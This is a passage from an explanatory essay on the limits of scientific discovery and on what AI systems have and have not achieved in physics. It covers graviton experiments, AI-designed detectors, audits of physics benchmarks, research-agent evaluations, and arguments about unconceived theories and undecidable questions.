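A positive result would not reveal the missing theory of quantum gravity. The low-energy theory that Donoghue describes already predicts that the diamonds become entangled, and any rival theory that agrees with it at low energies should predict the same. A clear negative result would be far more surprising, because it would mean that either gravity or quantum mechanics works differently than nearly all physicists expect.

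The experiment is also a long way off. The heaviest objects for which physicists have demonstrated such combinations of positions are clusters of several thousand sodium atoms, which a group in Vienna reported in 2025. Bose's diamonds would be over 30 million times as heavy, and a single collision with a gas molecule could spoil the result. The known laws allow the experiment, so a stronger intelligence could help with the practical work of creating a good enough vacuum, cooling the diamonds, limiting stray forces and sustaining a long effort.

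### Detecting a single graviton

Catching one graviton would be harder. The physicist Freeman Dyson estimated that if all the Earth's matter served as a detector, it would absorb about four gravitons from the Sun's hot interior in five billion years. In 2006 Tony Rothman and Stephen Boughn imagined a perfect detector with the mass of Jupiter in close orbit around a neutron star. It would catch roughly one graviton every ten years. But neutrinos would trigger it far more often than gravitons would, and a shield thick enough to stop the neutrinos would collapse into a black hole.

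Gravitational-wave observatories such as LIGO in the United States detect waves that each contain an enormous number of gravitons. Dyson argued that for LIGO to detect a single graviton, its mirrors would have to be so heavy that they would collapse into a black hole. He did not prove that every possible detector must fail.

Igor Pikovski and colleagues proposed a way around these estimates in 2024. They would cool a heavy metal bar until it vibrated as little as quantum theory allows, then wait for a strong gravitational wave. Such a wave would carry so many gravitons that the bar would have a reasonable chance of absorbing one, which would raise its vibration by a single step. If LIGO detected a wave of the right frequency at the same moment, the experimenters could attribute the step to the wave.

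Daniel Carney and two colleagues objected that such a step would not prove gravitons exist. A classical wave can also make a quantum bar jump by one step, just as a classical light wave can knock electrons out of a metal. Physicists settled the question for light with subtler measurements of how photons arrive, which would be far harder to make for gravity. Pikovski's proposal weakens Dyson's claim that experimenters could never see gravity exchange a single quantum of energy, but it does not yet give them a way to show that the wave itself comes in quanta.

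### Software that designs experiments

Experimenters might also improve their instruments by using computers to search for designs that people are unlikely to think of. The physicist Mario Krenn began doing this when his team could not find a way to produce a certain quantum state. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, recounts that Krenn left a program searching overnight and found a working, counterintuitive design the next day.

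*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) applied the idea to successors of LIGO. LIGO splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms and compares the returning light to detect tiny changes in the arms' lengths. One laser, two light detectors and ten mirrors or beam splitters can be connected in over 100 million ways. Trying them one by one would take too long, because each layout has its own distances and reflectivities to adjust.

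Krenn and colleagues instead simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers. Making a mirror fully transparent removes it from the design, so the program could change the layout by adjusting these numbers smoothly. It ran about a thousand searches at once, kept the best designs and removed parts that made no difference. The whole process took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

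For a fair comparison, they also optimized more than 50 settings of Voyager, a next-generation LIGO design by human physicists. They found 50 designs that did better than this improved Voyager. The table gives the largest gain in sensitivity for each type of target.

| Target | Frequencies | Gain over optimized Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of sources | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 | 6.8 |
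| Mergers of early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 | 9.0 |

Averaged over a whole frequency band, sensitivity improves by a factor of 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can see about 4.1 times as far, and so cover about 69 times the volume of space. Several of the best designs shine two weaker lasers into the arms from the far ends instead of sending one strong laser through the corner. Krenn and colleagues worked out afterwards why this helps.

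All of these gains come from simulations, and the main comparison leaves out noise from heat, which Krenn and colleagues treat separately. Nobody appears to have built any of the 50 designs, or Voyager. But Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, say that laboratories have carried out numerous smaller experiments with light that their programs designed. In 2018, for example, a group in Vienna used one of these designs to entangle three photons in a more complex way than anyone had managed before.

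These programs use the known laws to predict how each design will perform, so they can search for a more sensitive detector but not for the one most likely to reveal a law missing from the simulation. This limit may matter less than it seems, since astronomers have made many of their discoveries with instruments they built for something else. A stronger intelligence that could improve most kinds of instrument severalfold would probably find things nobody had thought to look for, even if the Planck scale stayed out of reach.

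### Evidence that disappears

Some evidence is available only for a limited time. In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) assume that dark energy stays constant, so the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. They argue that astronomers living when the longest-lived stars are burning out would then have no way to tell that the universe was expanding or that it began with a Big Bang.

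Astronomers today know that the universe is expanding because distant galaxies are moving away. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together, and they will merge into one large galaxy. Within about 100 billion years, the expansion will carry all other galaxies so far away that any new light they emit will never reach ours. Their older light will keep stretching and fading until nobody can detect it. Future astronomers will see a single galaxy surrounded by darkness, much as many astronomers pictured the universe around 1900.

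The cosmic microwave background will fade too. After 100 billion years its typical wavelength will be about a metre, and its intensity will have fallen by a factor of about a trillion. Later its frequency will fall below about 1,000 cycles per second. The thin gas between the stars reflects radio waves below that frequency, so the radiation will no longer enter the galaxy. Krauss and Scherrer calculate that this will happen before the universe is 50 times its present age, while some stars are still shining.

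Stars gradually erase the chemical evidence. The Big Bang left about a quarter of ordinary matter as helium, along with a little deuterium, but stars keep making helium and destroying deuterium. Helium could eventually make up 60 per cent of ordinary matter. Astronomers can now measure nearly original deuterium in distant gas clouds lit from behind by quasars, but the clouds and quasars will have vanished from view by then.

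General relativity would not help the future astronomers much. Its prediction that the universe must expand or contract depends on the assumption that matter fills space evenly, but they would see all matter gathered in one galaxy. Relativity allows a single galaxy in otherwise empty space to last for a very long time. They could work out from the ages of its stars that their galaxy had a beginning, but not what kind of beginning.

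Krauss and Scherrer probably go too far in saying that no observation could reveal the expansion. Avi Loeb pointed out in 2011 that galaxies occasionally fling out stars at enormous speed. Once such a star was far enough away, dark energy would make it speed up, and astronomers with good enough telescopes could see this. A sufficiently clever civilization might therefore still discover dark energy. But the detailed pattern in the microwave background would be gone, along with its evidence about the first moments of the universe. The astronomers might guess at a Big Bang, but they would have little reason to prefer it to other beginnings.

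Astronomers today may have lost evidence in the same way. If inflation happened, it thinned out whatever particles existed before it and stretched any earlier structure to sizes far larger than the part of the universe we can see. A law whose effects appeared only in those earlier conditions could have left no evidence that anyone could find.

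## What AI systems have found in physics so far

Nearly everything that AI systems have produced in physics, including better detector designs, works within the known laws. As of late 2026, no AI system has found a new fundamental law that experiments have confirmed. AI systems have rediscovered laws and patterns that physicists already knew and worked out new consequences of known laws. How impressive each result is depends on what data the system received, how much people contributed and who checked the answer.

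### Rediscovering known patterns

Programs have been finding equations in data for almost fifty years. In the late 1970s Pat Langley wrote BACON, which searched tables of measurements for products and ratios that stay constant. Given each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the time it takes to orbit, P, it found that D³/P² is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's program found equations of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. By 2020 AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, had recovered all 100 equations they had picked from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

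The people running these programs had already chosen which quantities to put in the table, and that choice was often the hardest part. For example, astronomers could measure only the directions of the planets, and they needed Copernicus's model of the Solar System to turn those directions into distances.

Particle physics has its own version of Kepler's tables. In the early 1960s Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman sorted the particles that feel the strong force into families of eight and ten. Gell-Mann called the scheme the Eightfold Way, and it led to the idea of quarks. One consequence is a formula that links the masses in a family of eight baryons:

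2(N + Ξ) = 3Λ + Σ,

where each letter stands for the average mass of one kind of baryon. With measured masses, the left side is 4,514 million eV and the right side 4,540 million eV, a difference of about 0.6 per cent. *Discover the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula with machine learning* (2022) describes a program that recovered the formula from the masses in the families of eight and ten. The families themselves were part of the input.

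In *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI* (2025), Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo also tried to recover the families. They gave a standard clustering program the mass, spin and lifetime of 36 strongly interacting particles and the leptons, and had it sort them into five groups. The strongly interacting particles tended to fall into the known families of eight, nine and ten. The electron and the neutrinos formed a group of their own.

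This is less impressive than it sounds, because spin alone would separate the four families, which each have a different value (0, ½, 1 or 3/2). Abdelhaq and colleagues included the leptons to test this objection, since leptons have the same spin as protons. The program kept the electron and neutrinos apart from the protons, but physicists could already do that by mass. It also didn't identify the symmetry that explains the families' sizes. Abdelhaq and colleagues themselves matched the program's groups to the known families, and they leave the symmetry to future work.

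The data also included information from after the period. Abdelhaq and colleagues use modern measurements, and although they describe the particles as known before 1960, these include the Ω⁻, found in 1964, and the tau, found in the 1970s. Because the Ω⁻ was already in its data, the program could not repeat the Eightfold Way's greatest success, which was to predict that particle. Gell-Mann noticed in 1962 that one family had nine known members and room for a tenth. The masses in that family rise in steps of about 150 million eV, so the missing particle should have had a mass of about 1,680 million eV. Its measured mass is 1,672 million eV.

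Abdelhaq and colleagues' result on decays is more convincing. For each particle, they made a list of ones and zeros showing which other particles appear anywhere in its chain of decays. A standard method for simplifying large tables then separated baryons, antibaryons and mesons, because every baryon's chain ends in a proton or neutron. The method had in effect found baryon number, a conserved quantity that the table did not include.

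They also grouped excited baryons by how they decay, and plotted each group's spin J against its mass m. The points followed

J = α′m² + J₀,

with a slope α′ of about 0.9 per GeV². Starting from the Δ baryon with spin 3/2 and a mass of 1.232 GeV, this puts the Δ with spin 7/2 at about 1.93 GeV, close to where experiments find it. Physicists have known this pattern since the early 1960s, and here too people chose what to plot.

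### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A system can predict motion accurately without having learned the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them very well. To test whether it had learned Newton's law, they gave it a few examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the rest. The test assumes that a network's extrapolations from a few examples show what it has learned.

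The forces the model predicted were wrong. An equation-finding program summarized them as a meaningless formula, which was different for each sample of solar systems. More data does not seem to fix the problem, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that it persisted with 20 billion units of training data.

A planet that orbits alone repeats the same ellipse, so a network can predict its path by fitting an ellipse to its past positions. Kepler could do the same decades before Newton. Newton's law is more valuable because it also covers comets, tides and falling apples, but it would do little to improve the predictions of a network trained only to predict the next point on an orbit.

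*From Kepler to Newton* finds that the network's design makes the difference. If the network can see only the last few positions, it cannot fit a whole ellipse. The next position is then approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a × (time step)²,

where a is the planet's acceleration. The network has to get a from somewhere, and Newton's law is what determines it. Under this restriction, the network's internal values did come to represent the gravitational force. But the restriction is itself a piece of physics, because it tells the network that the future depends only on the present state and not on the whole history.

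In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues used a neural network to obtain Newton's law of gravity from about 30 years of real positions of the Sun, planets and large moons. They built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, which left only the force to find. So far, networks have found laws of motion most reliably when people have supplied most of the framework.

### Models trained only on old text

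Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. He would train a language model only on text up to about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Several historical models exist, though they are small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930, including GPT-1900, with 3.3 billion adjustable numbers, and TypewriterLM, with 7.2 billion and a cutoff of 1913. The comparison measures how many bits a model needs per byte of text, and fewer bits mean better prediction. GPT-1900 needs 1.46 bits for text from before its cutoff and 2.04 for later text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small modern model, needs 0.86 before its cutoff and 1.21 after.

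None of these historical models is known to have derived relativity or quantum theory, but their failure would be weak evidence about what a stronger system could do. They predict even the writing of their own period worse than Llama predicts modern text. They are hard to improve much because little old text is available in digital form. GPT-1900 was trained on about 22 billion word fragments, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1.

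Success would be hard to interpret too. Later editions of old books often have modern introductions and notes that can reveal the answer. Einstein had published the idea that free fall cancels gravity by 1913, so a model with that cutoff might have been trained on it. The questions can also contain hints. An examiner who asks about Mercury's orbit, or about light knocking electrons out of metal, has picked out a puzzle that mattered from the many that physicists were discussing in 1900. A fair test would give the model the whole literature and no hint about where to look.

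### New consequences of known laws

The best-known new result is about gluon collisions. A gluon's spin can point along its direction of motion (plus) or against it (minus). For decades, the textbook result was that, in the simplest approximation, a collision involving four or more gluons has zero amplitude, and so zero probability, if exactly one gluon is minus and the rest are plus.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in the argument. The argument depends on a convenient choice of reference direction, which requires dividing by zero when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. They can line up this way only if some momenta are complex numbers, or in a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. When they do, the amplitude need not be zero.

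For four gluons, apart from factors that every such amplitude shares, it is

½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄),

where each s is +1 or −1 depending on the momenta of two of the gluons. The result is therefore always 1, 0 or −1. The formulas soon become unmanageable, and the one for six gluons has 32 terms.

The physicists chose the problem, found the gap in the old argument and worked out the cases up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, then simplified their results for the case in which one minus gluon decays into any number of plus gluons. It found a pattern and proposed a formula for n gluons, a product of n − 2 factors that are each 0 or 1, with an overall sign. An internal OpenAI model proved the formula in about 12 hours. Guevara and colleagues checked the formula by hand against the standard method of calculation and several consistency conditions.

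Two of the five authors work for OpenAI, so outside checks matter. Judging by later papers, the formula appears to be right. Guevara and colleagues themselves extended the result to gravitons in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), and credit AI models with a significant role at every stage. In that paper, a 44-term expression for five gravitons simplifies to a product of three short brackets in one range of momenta. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) obtains the same four-gluon amplitude from a calculation in curved space. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) extends the gluon result to a theory with additional symmetry. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, accepts the correction to the textbooks, although he is also writing a paper with Guevara.

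The formula follows from equations for the strong force that physicists have had since the 1970s, so it changes no fundamental law. It also cannot show up directly in a collider, where momenta are real numbers and time has only one dimension. It may still help theorists, because the simplicity of such formulas suggests a better way to do the calculations.

Other results are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that physicists have used AI agents (models that can run programs and search for information) in their research, and that Anthropic's Claude has carried out a nine-loop calculation, where each loop is a further level of correction. It also lists the Navier–Stokes problem among the open mathematical problems that agents have solved. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations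 for fluids, can break down in a finite time. That would be a major result about the equations, but it would not change the laws that govern the molecules in real fluids.

In 2025 Wentao Yu, Justin Burton and colleagues at Emory University published a study of dusty plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions with tiny solid particles floating in it. News reports presented it as new physics discovered by AI. The team tracked plastic particles in three dimensions and trained neural networks to predict their accelerations, with separate networks for drag, for gravity and background electric fields, and for the forces between particles. Together the networks accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the data.

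The forces between two particles were not equal and opposite. The particle upstream in the flow of ions attracted the one downstream, but the downstream particle repelled the upstream one. Plasma physicists expected this, because ions streaming past a negatively charged particle bunch up behind it and attract the next one. Newton's third law still holds once the momentum of the ions is included. Two other findings did contradict common assumptions in plasma theory. A particle's charge was not simply proportional to its radius, and the distance over which the force faded depended on the particle's size.

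The Emory team checked the networks by using them to infer each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the results matched. The forces are electrical, so the study corrects physicists' approximations for plasma but does not change the law of electromagnetism.

### A claim that failed under scrutiny

In 2023 a group at Berkeley reported in Nature that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Software proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning programs identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

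Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the lab had not discovered any new materials. They estimated that about two thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which different elements occupy the same positions at random. The software had predicted an ordered arrangement of those elements, and the lab's own analysis didn't properly test for a disordered one.

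Specialists could catch this mistake because the A-Lab's data were public and they knew what the known compounds looked like. Checking a claimed fundamental law would be much slower, since it would often require a new experiment.

### How well AI systems solve physics problems

For a while, test scores suggested that AI models were poor at advanced physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a group mainly from Yale, asked physicists to review the answers that six well-known tests had marked wrong (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). Most of the mistakes were in the tests. In one problem, the correct tension in a rope was √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit.

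On four of the tests, the physicists examined 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time and found only 12 genuine errors by the model. Adding the other two tests, which they audited differently, brings the total to 19 genuine errors in 308 cases.

| Test | Cases | Flawed question or answer key | Grading mistake | Model error | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
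| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47% → 79% |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 27% → 90% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13% → 95% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83% → 92% |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32% → 88% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61% → 87% |

The audit of those four tests left out questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so the 12 errors do not mean that it is right 95 per cent of the time. Even after correction, the model failed about one in five attempts on HLE-Physics. The scores before and after correction also cover somewhat different questions, because Ansari and colleagues removed many of the flawed ones. Three of the tests use published problems that may have been in the models' training data.

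One genuine error came on a problem in which a projectile explodes in flight and its fragments land at different times. All four of the model's attempts calculated the average landing position from the motion of the centre of mass, without checking whether that principle applied. It applies only to the positions of all the fragments at a single moment.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 new, unpublished problems from researchers. A leading specialist would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. One example requires finding a published black-hole calculation in five dimensions, adapting it to four and solving the resulting equations numerically. Two of the weaker models reused the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

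OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for less than three dollars each on average. It solved 46 without access to the web, so it must have memorized much of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues first thought it had failed several more, but after consulting the specialists who had set those problems, they found that the mistakes were in the specialists' solutions. They ran each system only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

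No system solved the remaining problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. This task is closer to discovering a law than any other in the collection. But the question involved a play on words, and one problem is far too few to show a general weakness.

### From problems to research projects

A physicist usually has to decide what to calculate before calculating it. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do both, using 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. The original projects took about 270 days on average. The agent receives any necessary data and the kind of brief a supervisor might give at the start of a project, but no method. It has up to 10 hours to do the research and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the physicist who set the task considers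 essential to a valid study.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27 per cent of its attempts (46 of 168). It got the numbers right in 46 per cent of attempts, which means that many attempts with correct numbers still failed as research. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of the problems Chandra and colleagues set, passed 23 per cent.

Physicists then read the records of 168 attempts by Astra at a slightly lower setting. Of the failures, 48 per cent involved insufficiently rigorous reasoning, 34 per cent poor physical intuition and 27 per cent problems with the literature, with many attempts having more than one. Plain mistakes in physics were less common. In some cases the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the error. In others it kept adjusting the wrong part of a program because it had not found the source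 of the problem.

You et al. report that the physicists' own papers score 96 per cent on the criteria that could be applied to them. Those physicists had months to write their papers, so the test does not compare AI with people working under the same conditions. Another AI model did most of the grading, and the human reviewers found that nine of Astra's 168 attempts had failed unfairly.

Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents fully solved none of them and made much less progress than similar agents had on open problems in mathematics. One likely reason is that a computer can check a formal proof, so an agent working on mathematics can try thousands of ideas and find out which one works. Such a check isn't enough in physics, because a proposed law can be free of mathematical errors and still be false.

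Chandra and colleagues think current agents also lack taste. When the agents had to suggest new problems, they focused on details a physicist would find uninteresting, and they were poor at switching from a problem that was too hard to a simpler one still worth solving. The researchers say they cannot quantify this impression.

### What the record predicts about a stronger system

The record is good evidence that a much stronger system would be excellent at working out the consequences of the known laws. Current systems already do specialist calculations cheaply, and they are quickly getting better at whole projects. In the tests by You and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 passed 9.5 per cent of attempts, and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released about two months later, passed 27.4 per cent. Because the pass rate is changing this fast, it is weak evidence of what a future system will be unable to do.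 A stronger system might well resolve calculations that physicists still dispute, or predict a new superconductor.

AI systems have not found a new fundamental law, but this is weak evidence about how fast they could find one. Since 1980 physicists have changed the accepted fundamental laws perhaps twice, or about once every 20 years, when they found that neutrinos have mass and that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Agents capable of research-level physics have existed for two years at most. A system that found laws at the same rate as the whole profession would have a 90 per cent chance of finding none in two years, and one that was ten times faster would still have a 37 per cent chance. Finding none is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely for the slower system as for the faster one.

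High scores on physics tests are also weak evidence that a system would find new laws. Every problem in these tests has a known answer, and most provide or assume the laws needed to solve them. A better test would require a system to find laws it cannot have read about. NewtonBench, a 2025 benchmark, altered familiar laws in 324 simulated tasks and let models run experiments to find the altered versions. The best models of the time often succeeded, but they did much worse when the systems were complicated or the measurements slightly noisy. Newer models might do much better, but the benchmark would still only test them on laws that simulated experiments can reveal.

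Predicting real measurements before anyone makes them would be a fairer test, because the results can't be in any training data. For example, a system could publish precise values for the two dark-energy numbers, w₀ and wₐ, before the five-year DESI results appear. One correct prediction could be luck, since theorists have already proposed many values. A long series of correct predictions, on measurements where physicists' own predictions disagreed, would be much better evidence that the system could find new laws.

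## Limits on what any mind could conceive or calculate

A system could predict measurements better than any physicist and still miss a law because it never considered the right idea. Human scientists have often been in that position. A stronger mind would consider more ideas, but it would still face some mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists often argue by elimination, listing the plausible explanations, ruling out all but one and accepting the one that remains. This works only if the true explanation was on the list. John Stuart Mill warned in the nineteenth century that besides the theories people compare, there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

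The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in a 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*, that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good alternatives to their theories. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives the example of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present. The evidence at each stage also supported the later theories, but nobody had thought of them yet. His most detailed cases come from nineteenth-century biology. Charles Darwin, for instance, assumed that parents' features directly cause similar features in their offspring, and never considered that hereditary material might cause both. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives too.

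Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that Stanford had mostly shown the failures of three biologists over about 25 years. Other scientists soon thought of what those three had missed, and far more people now work in science. Stanford answered in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that modern science is more conservative despite its size, because researchers depend on their colleagues' approval for jobs and grants. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally well-supported studies of unorthodox ones. If he is right, part of the problem is institutional, and a machine that doesn't need grants could avoid that part.

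In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) points out that scientists might miss theories because they are bad at thinking of them or because there are so many to think of. This distinction matters more for a stronger intelligence. Stanford's history supports only the first explanation, just as the fact that people rarely notice tigers doesn't show whether they live among many tigers or hardly any. The historical sample is also biased, because in any series of theories about the same thing, all but the latest will count as failures. If there are only a few plausible theories, each failure leaves fewer ways to be wrong. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), Ruhmkorff argues that science may eventually gain evidence that no plausible alternatives remain.

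A stronger mind would be better at thinking of theories, but it could not change how many plausible ones there are. Suppose it thinks of each plausible theory with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. Its chance of thinking of them all is about 90 per cent in a field with ten plausible theories, but about 0.004 per cent in a field with a thousand. The true theory is on its list 99 per cent of the time in both fields, a large improvement on human scientists. But in the second field it should almost never assume that its list is complete, and it would need much more data to choose between the theories on it.

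Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists miss alternative theories but denies that this undermines what they already know. Theories of the electron have differed greatly, but all of them gave it negative charge, which experimenters can use to control electrons precisely. He expects properties like this to survive in later theories. This is a good defence of the known laws in the range where physicists have tested them, but it doesn't help find the missing ones.

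Machines may help scientists find alternative theories they have not conceived. Spelda and Stritecky's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* proposes using machine learning to search for them. Physicists can also look for surprises without starting from a theory. Malone's *AI's black box problem* describes a search that the ATLAS team at CERN reported in 2024, in which a program learned what ordinary collisions look like and flagged unusual ones. The search found no significant departure from the Standard Model.

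A stronger mind's better ideas would help more with some problems than with others. Physicists already have more candidates for dark matter than they can test, so another good idea might change little. But they have hardly any explanations for the size of the cosmological constant that work without assuming a vast number of unseen regions, so a new idea there could matter a great deal.

### Whether some laws are beyond human understanding

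There may be theories that humans could never grasp. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey cannot grasp the idea of an electron, and McGinn sees no reason why evolution should have given humans a mind without such gaps. His main example is consciousness, which he thinks has a natural explanation that people cannot understand.

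Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires them to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argues that the same biological structure that lets humans learn some things easily must also put others out of reach. He adds that after Newton, scientists gave up on making intuitive sense of the world and settled for theories they could understand.

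The astronomer Martin Rees thinks machines may one day understand parts of physics that humans can't, just as humans understand quantum theory and chimpanzees don't.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects this comparison in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A universal computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run, and a person with enough paper and patience can do the same by hand. If thinking is a kind of computation, as Deutsch believes, no mind can do a kind of thinking that is impossible for the others. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can make new explanations, and he thinks only speed and memory limit this ability. For him, believing in a natural world that humans could never explain is much like believing in the supernatural.

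One objection to Deutsch is that a person can carry out every step of a program without understanding what it does. He can answer that understanding is itself a program, which a person could in principle come to run. But his condition that the person has enough time and memory is demanding. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. At that rate, a trillion-word explanation that nobody could shorten would take about 380 lifetimes to read. Deutsch would say that humans could extend their memories with machines. McGinn could accept this and still be right about the minds people have now, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

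If McGinn or Chomsky is right, finding some missing laws may require a mind that forms different concepts from ours, not just a faster one. Such a mind might have its own gaps and miss laws that humans find easy. If Deutsch is right, a stronger intelligence might find every missing law first, but people could eventually understand all of them. On either view, no mind could confirm a law that leaves no evidence.

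The history of physics does little to settle the dispute. Physicists took decades to find Bell's theorem, which students can follow in minutes, so a long delay does not show that an idea is beyond human understanding. The known fundamental laws are short, which favours Deutsch's view, but humans would have found the short ones first. In *A conversation with Claude*, the blogger Noah Smith suggests that nature may also contain stable, useful patterns too complicated for any human to hold in mind. He suggests looking for them in materials science and biology, where the complexity would come from many interacting parts, so he seems to be describing derived principles more than fundamental laws.

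Machines might also inherit human blind spots, because people design them and choose their training data. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* disputes that this strictly limits how new their results can be. A program can start from human assumptions and still reach a result that changes them, as Einstein did starting from Newton and Maxwell.

### Questions that no procedure can settle

One of the limits on every reasoner that works by computation concerns the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest-energy state. Physicists say a material has a gap if this energy stays above a fixed amount however large the sample is. In other materials, a large enough sample can absorb as little energy as one likes. The two kinds behave very differently near absolute zero.

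In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no general procedure can decide whether a given model of a quantum material has a gap. In their models, particles sit on a flat square grid and interact only with their neighbours. They chose the interactions so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer program running step by step. They then arranged the energies so that whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. A procedure that worked for every material would therefore determine which programs stop, and Turing had proved that no procedure can do that.

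The proof concerns infinite grids of particles, each with an enormous number of possible states, and nobody would find such a grid in a laboratory. A computer could in principle calculate the energies of any finite sample. But a sample can behave as if it had no gap up to some size and then develop one when it gets slightly larger, and there is no general way to predict that size.

The theorem also doesn't rule out finding the answer for any particular material. In 1983 Duncan Haldane predicted a gap in certain chains of magnetic atoms, and experiments and computer calculations have since supported his prediction. A stronger intelligence could settle many more such cases, each with its own argument, but it could not have one method that always works.

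In a 2002 lecture, Stephen Hawking gave up his earlier hope of a complete theory of physics, partly because of a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, it leaves some true statements unproved. But a physical law can be complete even if no one can work out all its consequences.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, shows the difference between finding a law and calculating its consequences. It consists of a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. No general procedure can determine whether one pattern will ever lead to another. Yet someone who knew only that a cell's next state depends on its current state and its number of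 live neighbours could find the law from 18 observations, one for each combination.

Real laws are harder to find than the rules of Conway's Game of Life because physicists cannot watch them act one cell at a time. They have to calculate what a proposed law predicts and compare that with experiments, though they only need to do this for some of its predictions. They accepted the theory of the strong force in the 1970s because its equations are easy to solve at high energies, but they did not calculate the proton's mass from it accurately until 2008.

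A correct theory could go unrecognized if all its testable predictions were too hard to calculate. String theory, which replaces particles with tiny strings, may have this problem. It appears to allow at least 10⁵⁰⁰ universes with different constants. In 2006, Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas studied simplified versions of the theory and showed that finding a universe with a cosmological constant as small as ours belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Most computer scientists think none exists. If string theory is right, even a much stronger intelligence might be unable to find the version that describes our universe, unless it discovered some structure that made the search easier.

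Ordinary quantum calculations also become too large very quickly. An exact description of 400 particles with two states each takes 2⁴⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10¹²⁰. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed about that many operations in its whole history. Quantum computers could avoid writing out all these numbers in some problems, though probably not in the hardest ones. Physicists mostly get around the difficulty by finding a simpler description. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer, for example, explained superconductivity without following every electron. A stronger intelligence should be very good at finding such descriptions.

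### How chaos limits prediction

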